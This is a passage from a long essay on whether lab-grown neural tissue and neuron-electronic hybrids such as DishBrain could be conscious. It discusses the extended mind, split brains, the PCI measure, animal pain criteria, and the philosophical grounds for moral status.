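Global workspace theory draws the boundary differently. It implies that electronics could be part of the subject if they were among the specialised processes that compete for the workspace and receive its broadcasts. DishBrain's cell culture had no known workspace for a computer to join.

### The extended mind

A well-known philosophical argument seems to favour the whole system. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address, while a woman named Inga simply remembers it. Otto always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts what it contains. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook therefore plays the same role for him as memory does for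 Inga, and that his belief about the address is partly in the notebook.

Even if a notebook can be part of Otto's mind, it gets its role from the wishes and plans of a mind he already has. A computer wired directly to cultured neurons is more closely connected to them than the notebook is to Otto, but the culture doesn't consult the computer or trust it. If anything, the software relies on the culture, because it uses the culture's activity to select a move.

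The argument also concerns beliefs, and most of a person's beliefs are not conscious at any moment. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even while she slept. So one can accept that Otto's belief extends into the notebook and still deny that his experience does. Clark himself argued in 2009 that the machinery of consciousness is probably all in the head. One of his reasons was that the brain's fast, finely timed activity does not continue intact through the slower body and the world beyond it. An electronic link could be fast enough to avoid this problem.

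### Split brains and sixty electrodes

The human brain is a better comparison, because it has two halves connected by a bundle of roughly 200 million fibres, the corpus callosum. Surgeons have sometimes cut this bundle to stop severe epilepsy from spreading.

In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested people after this operation. They flashed a picture on the left of a patient's view, so that it reached only the right hemisphere. Because the left hemisphere usually controls speech, the patient said they had seen nothing, but their left hand could pick out the matching object. Some philosophers and scientists concluded that the operation had produced two subjects in one head, but others disagree. In 2017 Yair Pinto and his colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate where an object had appeared anywhere in their view, either by speaking or by pointing with either hand,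 although they could not compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto's team took this as evidence of one subject with divided perception.

If cutting the 200 million fibres of the corpus callosum can divide a subject, a few dozen electrodes seem unlikely to join tissue and machine into one. The CL1 lets users operate 60 electrodes, so the corpus callosum has over three million times as many channels. That comparison is slightly unfair, because a brain is far larger than a culture. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so there is one callosal fibre for every 80, while a CL1 has one usable electrode for roughly every 13,000. Relative to size, the gap is still about 170-fold. Each electrode also affects a whole group of cells at once, whereas a fibre carries the output of one neuron.

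If Pinto is right that his patients remained single subjects, the much smaller connections that surgeons leave intact deeper in the brain may be enough for unity. But those connections join two halves that, unlike a culture and a laptop, grew up together and share a body, a brainstem and a cycle of sleep and waking.

A rich connection may be necessary for two systems to form a single subject, but it doesn't seem to be sufficient, even when both are living brains. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, have a bridge of tissue between their thalami, and their family says that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. They still have separate preferences and personalities.

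### What would make the electronics part of the subject

The link between the tissue and the electronics would have to run in both directions all the time, instead of only during a game, and reach small groups of cells separately. The electronics would also have to do some of the work on which experience depends. A camera with millions of channels into a brain would still be a sense organ. Theories disagree about what that work is, and therefore about which machines could do it.

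| View | What the electronics would need |
|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | To run part of the computation that produces experience |
| Global workspace theory | To send content to the workspace and receive its broadcasts |
| IIT | Physical wiring that forms dense loops with the cells, so that the combined Φ is the highest |
| Seth's view | To take part in keeping the system alive, in a sufficiently life-like way |
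| Block's view | Possibly the same mechanisms that neurons use |

An ordinary computer could qualify under the first two views. It could hardly qualify under IIT, however many electrodes connected it to the cells.

Adding more electrodes to today's cultures would not by itself do much to make the electronics part of a conscious subject, since the cultures may not contain one. That is more likely to happen in a brain that is already conscious. If a chip took over the work of a damaged piece of someone's cortex, exchanging signals with the surrounding tissue as the original cells did, the person could report what had changed, which a culture cannot do. The report would not settle whether the chip had become part of the subject, for the same reasons that Chalmers's replacement argument is disputed.

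## Tests for experience in systems that cannot report it

A culture on a chip cannot say whether it feels anything, so any test has to rely on a marker, an observable sign that researchers have already linked to experience elsewhere, usually in people who can describe what they experience. Adrian Owen's tennis test for unresponsive patients relies on such a marker. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) describes several others, including the sniff test, in which a patient shows a sign of consciousness by breathing in less when there is a smell than when there is plain air.

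A marker is highly specific if systems without experience rarely show it, and highly sensitive if systems with experience usually do. The tennis test is highly specific in people, because it's hard to see how an unconscious patient could follow the instruction. It is less sensitive, because a conscious patient could fail it by being deaf or not understanding the instruction. A marker's specificity and sensitivity also depend on what is being tested. Chatbots follow instructions too, but Bayne and colleagues find it implausible that this is reliable evidence of consciousness in an AI.

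Tissue in a dish can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to whether it has experiences. Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* points out that organoids would not pass the clinical test for consciousness because they cannot blink or recoil from a painful stimulus. They have no eyelids or limbs, so they would fail even if they felt pain.

### How PCI works

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) does not require the patient to understand or move. It measures how complicated the brain's response is to a pulse of stimulation. Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and their colleagues introduced it in 2013, taking the idea from integrated information theory. The calculation has five steps:

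1. A magnetic coil held against the head makes a patch of cortex fire. The researchers repeat the pulse many times.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the response, and software estimates which parts of the cortex produced it.
3. A program averages the responses and compares each part of the cortex, at each moment, with its activity before the pulse. It writes 1 if the difference is statistically significant and 0 if not. This removes most of the activity that has nothing to do with the pulse.
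4. A compression program reads through the resulting grid and counts the chunks it needs to rebuild it. It copies from what it has already read for as long as it can, and starts a new chunk each time the copy breaks down.
5. The program adjusts this count for the size of the grid and the proportion of 1s, so that a response does not score highly just because it is large.

The formula is

PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H)

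where c is the number of chunks and L is the number of entries in the grid. H is the entropy of the entries, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), where p is the proportion of 1s. If half the entries are 1s, H is 1.

Suppose eight sites are recorded at eight moments, giving 64 entries (log₂ 64 = 6). The two invented responses below each contain 32 ones.

| Response | Grid, one moment after another | Chunks | PCI |
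|---|---|---|---|
| All sites fire together, then all stop | 11111111 11111111 11111111 11111111 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 | 3 | 3 × 6 / 64 = 0.28 |
| Different groups of sites fire at different moments | 11110000 11110000 00111100 00001111 11001100 11001100 11001100 00001111 | 8 | 8 × 6 / 64 = 0.75 |

The three chunks in the first response are a single 1, a long run of 1s that ends with the first 0, and the remaining 0s. The second response has just as much activity but takes more chunks to describe. In deep sleep, a pulse usually produces either a brief response near the coil or a uniform wave, both of which compress well. In a waking brain, the activity spreads to different regions at different times.

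### PCI in patients

In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and her colleagues tested PCI on 150 people who were awake, asleep or under anaesthesia, and who could describe their experiences at the time or afterwards. A cutoff of 0.31 separated every conscious condition from every unconscious one. The team chose the cutoff to fit these same people, which makes the perfect separation a little less impressive.

The team then applied the cutoff to patients who could not communicate. It classified as conscious 36 of the 38 patients who showed minimal signs of awareness and 9 of the 43 who showed none. Those nine may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the test may have been wrong.

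The most useful test of PCI comes from people given the anaesthetic ketamine. They don't respond to anything, but they often report vivid dreams when they wake, and their PCI during the anaesthesia is high. PCI therefore seems to follow experience more closely than it follows responsiveness, and testing tissue in a dish for experience requires a marker of that kind.

### PCI in slices and cultures

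Neuroscientists have adapted PCI to tissue by replacing the coil and scalp electrodes with electrodes that touch the cells. In 2018 Mattia D'Andola and colleagues tested slices of ferret cortex, which produce slow waves like those of deep sleep. When the team added chemicals that help keep a brain awake, more irregular activity replaced the slow waves and the response to a pulse became more complex.

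Ilaria Colombi and colleagues tried something similar in 2021 with flat cultures of cortical neurons on microelectrode arrays. They added carbachol, a drug that imitates one of the brain's waking signals. The cultures' spontaneous activity became much more complex, but their PCI rose only moderately. The team suggested that a high PCI also requires the right circuit architecture, which a culture lacks.

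This is mild evidence against experience in cultures. A high value would have been harder to interpret. The cutoff of 0.31 comes from magnetic pulses and scalp recordings. Changing the electrodes, the pulse or the significance test changes the result, so 0.4 in a dish is not equivalent to 0.4 in a patient. Casarotto's team also compared different states of human brains, all of which could be conscious at other times. Such comparisons can show that PCI distinguishes a waking person from a sleeping one, but not that it distinguishes things that can have experiences from things that can't.

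If the more complex response in the ferret slices meant that experience had returned, then a sliver of cortex in a dish would be conscious. Most neuroscientists would sooner conclude that the measure gives false positives in slices. They are probably right, but they would be relying on their prior beliefs about slices rather than on the test.

Simpler measures are even less informative. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* treats synchrony, rhythms and entropy in organoids as "quantifiable metrics for proto-conscious states". But synchrony is extreme in a generalised seizure, when people lose consciousness, and radio static has high entropy. DishBrain's cultures had higher entropy at rest than while playing *Pong*, so if high entropy were a sign of experience, they would have had more experience at rest.

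### Assembloids under anaesthesia

Anaesthesia offers another kind of marker, because it reliably removes experience in people and produces a recognisable electrical pattern. Propofol makes cortical neurons fire less and adds slow waves in which they alternate between activity and silence. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), showed for the first time that human brain assembloids can reproduce the characteristic electrical changes of general anaesthesia, according to UCLA Health's *Stem cell-derived brain models offer a new window into how anesthesia works*.

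*Causal mechanisms of anesthetic induction and emergence in human cortical organoids*, a UCLA grant record, describes using lab-grown tissue to study how anaesthetics affect the cortex on its own. In a whole brain, the drugs act on the cortex and deeper structures at once, so it is hard to tell which effect produces the electrical pattern seen under anaesthesia. The researchers fused networks of excitatory and inhibitory human neurons into tissue that resembled only cortex. Its rhythms were like those of the awake human cortex, and in preliminary tests with propofol it showed some of the hallmarks seen in a person being anaesthetised.

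Treating the same change in rhythm as a sign of experience in an assembloid assumes that the awake-like rhythm came with experience in the first place. In patients, the change accompanies a loss of consciousness, and they can tell doctors that they were conscious before the drug took effect. Nobody can establish that the tissue was conscious beforehand, so the change alone doesn't show that the assembloid had any experience to lose.

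A simpler explanation is that propofol strengthens the signals by which neurons inhibit one another, and the assembloids contain neurons with the receptors it acts on. *The Differential Impact of Three Different Anesthetics on Large-Scale Neuronal Activity* (Ghenciulescu, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) examined how anaesthetics affect large groups of neurons in slices of rat brain, so an effect on isolated tissue is not a new finding. Ether even stops a Venus flytrap from closing. The assembloids' electrical response to propofol was therefore about as likely if the tissue had no experience as if it had some, so it is not evidence for either.

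The study weakens the case for using the electrical pattern as a marker of experience outside the human body. If cortical tissue can produce both the awake and the anaesthetised rhythms by itself, their presence in a dish shows that the tissue has working cortical circuits, not that it has experiences. This doesn't affect anaesthetists, because they know their patients were conscious before the anaesthetic.

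### Experience or information processing

According to a paper that Neuroscience News covered in 2026, popular methods in human experiments confuse awareness with general information processing, so claims about sentience in AI, animals, fetuses and organoids rest on ambiguous criteria.

The paper criticises visual masking, among other methods. In masking experiments, researchers flash a picture for a few hundredths of a second and follow it with a pattern, the mask. People see the picture on only some trials, and the researchers attribute the difference in brain activity to awareness. But the mask also disrupts the brain's processing of the picture, so the difference may only reflect how much processing took place. The paper makes the same objection to experiments that use very faint stimuli, and to binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and people see them alternately.

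Experimenters can partly meet this objection by keeping performance equal. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham showed people a shape followed by a mask, a second figure that makes the first harder to see. People identified the shape equally well at two different delays, but reported seeing it less often at one of them. Brain activity also differed between the two delays, and a difference in accuracy could not explain this. The processing may still have differed in some way that accuracy doesn't measure.

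The objection matters more for hybrids than for people. In a healthy adult, rich processing and experience nearly always occur together, so a marker of one is a fair guide to the other. But engineers build hybrids to process information, so a marker that measures processing rather than experience would produce false positives in them. The objection also applies to PCI. Deep sleep and most anaesthetics reduce the brain's ability to combine information as well as its experience, and a high PCI under ketamine shows only that brain activity remains complex while the person dreams.

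### The criteria for animal pain

Biologists who study pain in animals face the same difficulty and have no human reports to start from, so they look for many different signs at once. The most influential list, from a 2021 review for the British government by Jonathan Birch and his colleagues, has eight criteria. They were highly confident that octopuses met seven of them and true crabs five. Britain then included octopuses, crabs and their relatives in its animal sentience law.

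The table combines two criteria about brain regions into one and shows which signs researchers could look for in neural tissue. The last column is for a hypothetical robot controlled by living neurons.

| Sign in animals | Flat culture | Organoid or assembloid | Robot controlled by living neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors, the cells that detect harm | Possible, if someone adds them | Present in some assembloids | Electronic sensors could replace them |
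| Brain regions that combine information, connected to the nociceptors | No | Connections only | Depends on the tissue |
| Painkillers or local anaesthetics change the response | Testable, but weak evidence | Testable, but weak evidence | Testable |
| Trading harm against reward | Only through a computer | Only through a computer | Testable |
| Tending a wound | No | No | Testable |
| Learning to avoid harm | Only through a computer | Only through a computer | Testable |
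| Seeking out painkillers when injured | No | No | Testable in principle |

Tissue without a body can meet the anatomical criteria fairly easily. In 2025 Sergiu Pașca's laboratory described an assembloid of four parts that imitate the human pathway for touch and pain: sensory neurons, spinal cord, thalamus and cortex. Capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, triggered activity in the sensory neurons, and activity in the four parts was coordinated. When the team disabled a gene without which people cannot feel pain, the coordination broke down. The assembloid therefore has nociceptors and a route to the cortex, but the list also includes brain regions that combine signals about harm with other information, and this tissue has no other information to combine.

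Cortical tissue may also be the wrong place to look for pain. *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* (Dolan, 2026) reports that stimulating a person's cortex can make them see light or hear sounds but almost never hurts, which two neuroscientists take as a sign that raw consciousness depends on the brainstem. Pain may instead require several regions working together, so that stimulating one isn't enough. On either explanation, an organoid made only of cortex is unlikely to feel pain, even if it has some other kind of experience.

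A drug's effect on tissue is weak evidence of experience, since painkillers and local anaesthetics act on individual neurons. An animal's choice to seek the drug is stronger evidence. Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acid in one arm and found that they came to prefer the chamber where she had given them a local anaesthetic, whereas uninjured octopuses did not. Trade-offs are also informative. Hermit crabs that receive an electric shock are less likely to abandon a good shell than a poor one, so they seem to weigh the shock against the shell's quality. Both tests require needs and choices, which a cell culture lacks unless engineers supply them.

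The ordinary tests for insects also apply to an insect with an implant, though the implant can interfere with them. A beetle that keeps grooming an antenna that has an electrode in it might be in pain, or the current might be triggering the movement directly.

### Systems trained to show a marker

The robot looks like the best candidate because most of the entries in its column are "testable", but engineers could also train it to pass the tests. They could send its neurons regular pulses each time it rubbed a damaged leg and random pulses each time it ignored the damage. If the training worked, the robot would tend its leg about as convincingly as a bumblebee tends a wound.

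Wound-tending in a bee is evidence of pain because nobody taught the bee to do it and pain is one of the better explanations. The robot's training fully explains the same behaviour, and if the decoder also learns, the cells may have contributed little to the behaviour.

Selection can distort test results just as training can. If a laboratory searched for a high PCI as widely as Zhou and colleagues searched for the best settings in the food-finding task, it would probably find one, but the score would partly reflect the search. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because engineers who believe that tissue with complex responses computes better would select for it anyway.

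A trained system could still feel something. Children learn from adults to say that something hurts, and they mean it. But children also cry and flinch without being taught, which supports what they say, and the robot would need similar support. Researchers can look for it by testing for signs that played no part in the robot's design or training. If engineers had trained the robot only to walk, and it then began to protect an injured leg and give up rewards to rest it, they would have a reason to consider whether it felt pain.

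Bayne and colleagues describe a test for AI based on this principle. The AI must be "boxed", or cut off from outside information, and it passes if it spontaneously understands and uses concepts about inner experience. The test would not be valid for a hybrid that included an ordinary language model, because the model's training data would already have contained thousands of descriptions of pain, and it could produce another regardless of what the neurons were doing.

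### From humans to distant cases

Tests for consciousness are hard to validate because nobody has an independent way to check the results. Bayne and colleagues discuss three responses to this problem. One is to argue that a new test is a version of one that people already accept. For example, if a patient who squeezes a hand on request is conscious, then so is one who imagines playing tennis on request. This argument works well for patients, but it can't justify using the test on a system for which no accepted test exists.

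Researchers can also derive a test from a theory, as Casali and colleagues did with PCI. Such a test is only as reliable as the theory, and the theory itself needs support from tests, so the reasoning risks being circular.

Bayne and colleagues favour a gradual approach modelled on the history of the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch and built thermometers that roughly agreed with those judgments. The thermometers proved more consistent than touch, so people began using them to correct their judgments. Consciousness researchers would start with adults who can report their experiences and keep the tests that agree with one another. They would then try those tests on similar groups, such as sedated people, brain-injured patients and infants, and revise their confidence in each test before moving to less similar ones. Organoids, xenobots and AI would come late.

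This is the most promising plan available, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that consciousness is a natural kind, meaning that conscious systems share an underlying nature for the tests to converge on, as hot things do. If "conscious" is instead a word like "weed", which covers plants with little in common, the tests may agree in humans but disagree in other systems. The second is that the tests make different mistakes. If they all respond to the general health of a mammal's cortex, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In practice, hardly any of the human tests could be compared in tissue, because most require hearing, language or smell.

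In a special issue of *Neuron* on 11 November 2026, Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France set out an experimental framework for testing whether brain organoids are conscious. They want to prepare now for the possibility. Weiler (2026), in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, reports that Melloni does not think today's organoids are conscious, but thinks future ones could conceivably be because the technology is moving so fast. She also supports an international body to regulate the research.

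An older test that Dehaene helped develop for patients shows what it would take to adapt a human test to tissue. Patients repeatedly hear a short sequence of identical tones followed by a different one. Then they hear a sequence in which all the tones are identical, which breaks the pattern set by the earlier sequences. A brain can react to an odd tone without consciousness, but reacting to the odd sequence seems to require that the person has noticed the pattern.

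Electrical pulses could replace the tones. Cortical cultures can already respond differently to a rare pulse, but that part of the test doesn't indicate consciousness. If an organoid also reacted to the odd sequence, it would have kept track of a rule over several seconds. A simple program can do that too, so the reaction would be weak evidence of consciousness without other signs.

Brett Kagan and the ethicists J. Lomax Boyd and Julian Savulescu propose using simple cell cultures to check the measures of experience. Cultures are cheap, and researchers can change one feature of them at a time. If a measure gives a high reading in a layer of cells that almost everyone regards as incapable of experience, then either the measure gives false positives or the common view of those cells is wrong. Kagan has a commercial interest in the first conclusion.

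The proposal is most useful for questions that don't require assuming the cells feel nothing. Researchers can test whether a measure gives the same result twice, whether it depends on the number of electrodes, and whether two measures that rise together in a brain also rise together in a dish. Colombi's team had already found that PCI did not keep pace with the complexity of spontaneous activity, so anyone who had measured only the latter might have concluded that the cultures were waking up.

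## What would give a hybrid moral status

Finding experience in a hybrid would matter morally only if experience, or something that comes with it, makes a being count for its own sake. Philosophers call a property that does this a ground of moral status. According to DeGrazia's *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022), a being has moral status if it has interests, people have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests. For example, tormenting a cat for fun is wrong because it harms the cat, regardless of who owns it.

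### Sentience

DeGrazia argues that sentience is sufficient and necessary for moral status. If a cat's suffering is enough to explain why tormenting it is wrong, any other being that can suffer also has moral status. A being that cannot have pleasant or unpleasant experiences cannot care what happens to it, so nobody can do anything for its sake. DeGrazia uses "pleasant" and "unpleasant" broadly, to include satisfaction, frustration and any other form of caring. A robot that minded getting a child to school late would therefore count as sentient, even if it had no sense of touch.

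On this ground, intelligence alone does not give a hybrid moral status. The bioethicist Tamra Lysaght, who has co-written work on biological computers with DishBrain's inventors, says such computers could show human-like intelligence without having moral status (Science in Public's *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?*). She and her co-authors cite Jeremy Bentham, who wrote of animals that the question is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

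A common objection to basing moral status on sentience is that nobody can tell which unfamiliar beings are sentient, so moral status should depend on something people can observe. Lavazza and Reichlin (2023), in *Human Brain Organoids*, answer that this confuses what gives a being moral status with how people find out whether it has that status. They are right. A poison is dangerous because of what it does to the body, whether or not anyone has a test for it.

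DeGrazia mostly sets aside "bio-bots", robots that contain neural tissue. He presumes that they could become conscious once engineers overcome the technical obstacles, because neural tissue can support consciousness. But people under general anaesthesia are unconscious even though their neurons are alive, so living neurons alone are not enough for consciousness, let alone sentience.

### What could be good or bad for a culture

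It is hard to say what could feel good or bad to a layer of neurons. An animal feels hungry partly because specialised neurons deep in its brain monitor nutrients and hormones in the blood. A culture of cortical neurons has no such system, so even if it had experiences, we would have no reason to think that running out of nutrients felt like hunger.

It is also doubtful that a brain organoid could feel pain. Koplin and Savulescu (2019), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, point out that the brain has no pain receptors, so an organoid might be unable to feel pain unless it developed meninges, the membranes around the brain, which do have them. But the lack of receptors doesn't rule out pain, because after some strokes people feel severe pain in a healthy arm or leg due to damage in the brain itself. A better reason for doubt is that stimulating a person's cortex almost never hurts.

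Koplin and Savulescu add that an organoid might suffer from sensory deprivation. People find long isolation from sights and sounds distressing, but they are used to seeing and hearing. Isolation could distress tissue that has never had senses only if neurons have some built-in need for input. Cortical neurons do respond more readily when they receive too little input, but this doesn't show that anything is distressed.

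### Random pulses and artificial suffering

The most specific suggestion is that DishBrain's feedback might hurt. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, base their argument on the theory that the experiment's designers used:

1. According to the free energy principle, the cells act in ways that make their input more predictable.
2. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, partly in work with Karl Friston, has built a theory of consciousness on this principle. It holds that rising uncertainty feels unpleasant and falling uncertainty feels pleasant.
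3. The pulses after a miss are unpredictable by design.
4. If the theory is right and the culture is conscious, a miss could therefore feel bad.

Milford and colleagues then apply four conditions that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger considers necessary for suffering. The being must be conscious. It must have a model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. It must have preferences that the world can frustrate, leaving it in a bad state. The experience must also seem so real that the being cannot distance itself from it.

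They doubt that DishBrain's culture is conscious, because it is so small and simple compared with a human brain. But they don't rule out a rudimentary self-model, since self-models seem to help organisms adapt, and the culture does adapt. On Solms's theory, the culture could also be in a bad state. They see no reason to think it could distance itself from an experience, because that takes extra processing that rarely seems to have evolved. They find no clear evidence that the culture suffers, but say that suffering would be consistent with the theory held by DishBrain's own designers.

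The argument is a fair challenge to Friston, who worked on both DishBrain and Solms's theory, but his DishBrain co-authors can accept the free energy principle without accepting that uncertainty feels like anything. Solms also describes displeasure as a departure from a homeostatic set point, a level the body has to maintain, such as a certain temperature. A miss at *Pong* brings unpredictable pulses but does not affect the culture's warmth or food, so the uncertainty seems to be the wrong kind to cause displeasure on Solms's account.

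Kagan and colleagues' measurements don't fit well either. By one measure, the entropy of the cells' firing was higher after silence than after random pulses. If entropy tracked displeasure, silence would have been the harsher punishment. Adapting is also poor evidence of a self-model, since bacteria adapt when they follow a trail of food.

A more general reply is that a training signal need not be felt. The rats with severed spinal cords learned from shocks that most researchers assume they could not feel, so a culture learning to avoid random pulses is not evidence that the pulses hurt.

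But the reply shows only that a training signal can work without suffering, not that DishBrain's signal does. In conscious animals, the signals that teach avoidance are usually unpleasant. A child learns from a burn partly because it hurts. If other evidence ever showed that a culture had experiences, the pulses that follow its mistakes would be the first place to look for suffering.

### Experience without pleasure or pain

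An organoid might one day have experiences without being sentient, if none of them felt good or bad. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* distinguishes neutral experience, experience that feels good or bad, and more developed thought, and predicts that neutral experience would be the easiest for an organoid to develop.

DeGrazia thinks neutral experience would not be enough for moral status. He imagines a robot that thinks consciously but cannot enjoy, dislike or want anything, and concludes that nothing could be done for its sake. The philosopher Frances Kamm objected that angel-like beings might feel no pleasure or displeasure but still prefer to act morally, and stopping them would seem to go against their interests. DeGrazia replies that if the angels care whether they succeed, they will feel some frustration when they fail, so they are sentient. If they are completely indifferent,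 nothing can harm them, and he thinks much of the point of moral status is to protect those who can be harmed.

This reply depends on DeGrazia's broad definition of sentience, and one could insist that the angels care without feeling anything. He allows for this by suggesting that readers who disagree could grant moral status to any conscious being that is either sentient or has values. That would matter for some future robots but hardly at all for today's tissue. Having values requires far more than having a neutral sensation, so an organoid that experienced only a patch of grey would have no values.

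Other philosophers think that consciousness is valuable in itself. Milford and colleagues cite Uriah Kriegel, who found general agreement that it has value but serious disagreement about why. Joshua Shepherd thinks the value lies instead in the particular experiences that consciousness makes possible, such as pleasure or complex thought. The grey patch example supports Shepherd's view, since it is hard to see what the organoid would lose if the patch disappeared. Lavazza and Reichlin doubt that such cases would arise, because they find it hard to imagine an experience that feels neither good nor bad.

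### Agency and interests

One might think that a being that pursues goals has an interest in reaching them, even if it feels nothing. On that view, a cell culture that moves a paddle towards a ball could have interests.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose a measurable minimum requirement for agency. The simplest systems only react, like an ordinary thermostat. Others have a memory but always process information by the same rule. In a third class, the system's own activity changes the rule, and only these systems could be agents. A culture that really learned *Pong* would belong to this class. So does an adaptive memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on its past, which the team simulated. They conclude that minimal agency does not confer moral status and that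 only conscious agency would. This conclusion is convenient for Cortical Labs, but it is hard to disagree with when a single electronic component meets the same minimum requirement.

To take a simpler example, a chess program pursues checkmate, but beating it does not wrong it. This seems to be because losing cannot matter to the program, not because programmers gave it the goal. Evolution gave a mouse its goals, and thwarting a mouse can still harm it.

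In 2024 the ethicists J. Lomax Boyd and Nethanel Lipshitz proposed four grounds for moral status. The first is an evaluative stance, which means that things matter to the being and covers preferences and values as well as pain. The second is self-directedness, roughly the ability to guide one's own life, with a sense of oneself as lasting over time. The third is agency, the capacity to act on one's aims, and the fourth is other-directedness, a concern with others that goes beyond communicating with them. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren included reasoning in a similar list in 1973, but Boyd and Lipshitz leave it out because ordinary computers and flat cell cultures can also solve new problems.

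They connect these qualities with aspects of consciousness that biologists study in animals. For example, Boyd (2024) suggests looking for an evaluative stance by asking whether the being's decisions involve evaluation. Boyd and Lipshitz think it is too soon to attribute any moral status to organoids.

The list is useful because a hybrid could have one of these qualities without the others, but they do not seem equally important. A delivery robot that planned its own route, monitored its battery and helped other robots would show outward signs of everything on the list except an evaluative stance. But if nothing mattered to the robot, it is hard to see how switching it off could wrong it. The other three qualities seem to affect how much a being counts only if things matter to it.

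### Being alive

If being alive gave moral status, every hybrid would have a claim to it because it has living parts. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) write in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* that sunlight and water seem good for a plant, and a hungry herbivore seems bad for it, even if the plant feels nothing. Some philosophers conclude that plants matter morally for their own sake. If natural life is valuable in itself, artificial life might be too.

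DeGrazia answers that a car needs oil and a painting needs protection from vandals, but neither has interests. The comparison is not quite fair, because people decide what cars and paintings are for, whereas a plant would need water even if there were no people. Still, something can need water without minding the lack of it. DeGrazia says that if someone convinced him that a corpse was sentient, he would accept that it had moral status, so being alive is not what matters to him. He also cites an argument by John Basl and Joseph Bowen that any interests plants have would weigh little against those of sentient beings.

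It is even less clear what is good for the living part of a hybrid than what is good for a plant. A plant is a whole organism that grows and reproduces, so it makes some sense to say that it can do well or badly. A strip of muscle is only a part, which helps a mouse move when it is in the mouse and serves an engineer's purpose when it is on a piece of gel. Its cells can be healthy or sick, but that seems too little to give it moral status, because the same is true of the cells people destroy when they brush their teeth.

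Witkowski and Schwitzgebel also mention a proposal that hybrids could have moral status because they help an ecosystem thrive. This may be a good reason to protect a useful hybrid, but it is based on the ecosystem's value rather than on anything that matters to the hybrid.

### Human cells

Many people would feel differently about a cell culture if its neurons were human. Lavazza (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, argues that a conscious organoid would deserve special consideration both for having experiences and for its human origin.

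DishBrain used both mouse and human cells, which makes it easy to test the second reason. Suppose a mouse culture and a human culture both suffered, equally intensely, for one minute. It is hard to see why the source of the cells would make either culture's suffering worse. A year after DishBrain, Lavazza suggested that scientists could study consciousness in primate organoids instead, but noted that these might also become conscious and feel pain. If that possibility is a reason not to harm them, the reason does not depend on human origin.

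The word "human" also has two meanings here. Human cells are cells that come from a human being, while a human experience is one that resembles what people experience, which depends on a human body, human senses and usually years among other people. A culture can be made of human cells without having any human experiences. Researchers have grown cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour since 1951, and hardly anyone thinks that a flask of these human cells has moral status. A culture of human neurons may be a better candidate, but only because neurons might support experience, and mouse neurons might too. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* likewise holds that having human neurons does not by itself confer moral status.

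A more careful version of the argument relies on membership in the human species. Many people believe that every member has full moral status, including newborn babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities. They can believe this without extending it to a culture of human cells, which is no more a member of the species than a blood sample is.

Using human cells creates obligations to their donors. Someone who gave blood for medical research might reasonably object if a company used neurons grown from it to play a violent game. The company would owe her an explanation even if the neurons had no moral status.

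### The potential to become a person

Human embryos receive some protection in many countries, although early ones have no nervous system. In the 1980s, Britain's Warnock Committee recommended that research on embryos stop at 14 days. Milford and colleagues report that the committee relied on human origin, the potential to feel pain and the potential to become an individual human being. They think DishBrain arguably meets the first two conditions.

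Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp (2025), in *When to create embryos or organoids for research*, explain the 14-day limit differently. At about that point, it becomes clear whether the embryo will develop into one individual or two. This explanation is closer to the committee's reasoning. Nothing comparable happens in a cell culture.

A stronger claim about potential comes from Lavazza and Massimini (2018), in *Cerebral organoids*. They first say that if organoids showed "a glimpse of sensibility", researchers would need to discuss the ethics of using them. That is reasonable, but they go on to argue that an organoid with the potential for cognition might have some of the protection that persons have. The argument runs roughly as follows:

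1. An organoid that shows a glimpse of sensibility has at least the potential for cognition, and therefore for thought.
2. A being that can think can also be rational.
3. Rationality is what makes a being a person.
4. An organoid with this potential would not be a person in the usual sense, but nobody could treat it merely as a commodity or a means.

The weakest step in the argument is the move from sensibility to thought. A mouse can feel, but nobody considers it a potential person. If a slight capacity to feel were enough to make something a potential person, people would have to stop using mice and most other animals merely as means. Some people would welcome that, but because animals suffer, not because they might become persons.

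The last step is doubtful too, because the potential to become something does not give a being that thing's rights. A medical student is a potential doctor but may not yet prescribe drugs. Defenders of embryos can reply that personhood is different, since an embryo is already the individual that will later be a person. However, Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that organoids have nothing like the same potential. An embryo can develop into a conscious person if nothing interrupts it, while an organoid left in its dish remains a piece of tissue. Lavazza and Reichlin accept this difference too.

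Potential matters in another way when researchers expect tissue to become conscious later. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* considers a human organoid that becomes conscious only after a transplant. The organoid would gain moral status at that point, so the researchers would have knowingly created a being that they were already using in an experiment. They would therefore have a reason to reconsider before the transplant, for the sake of the future being, even if the unconscious organoid has no moral status.

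### Relationships and respect

Some philosophers, including Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, base moral status on how people relate to a being rather than on its inner properties. This view fits some everyday behaviour, since the same family might bury a pet rabbit and eat another rabbit. It also avoids the problem of determining whether a being has experiences.

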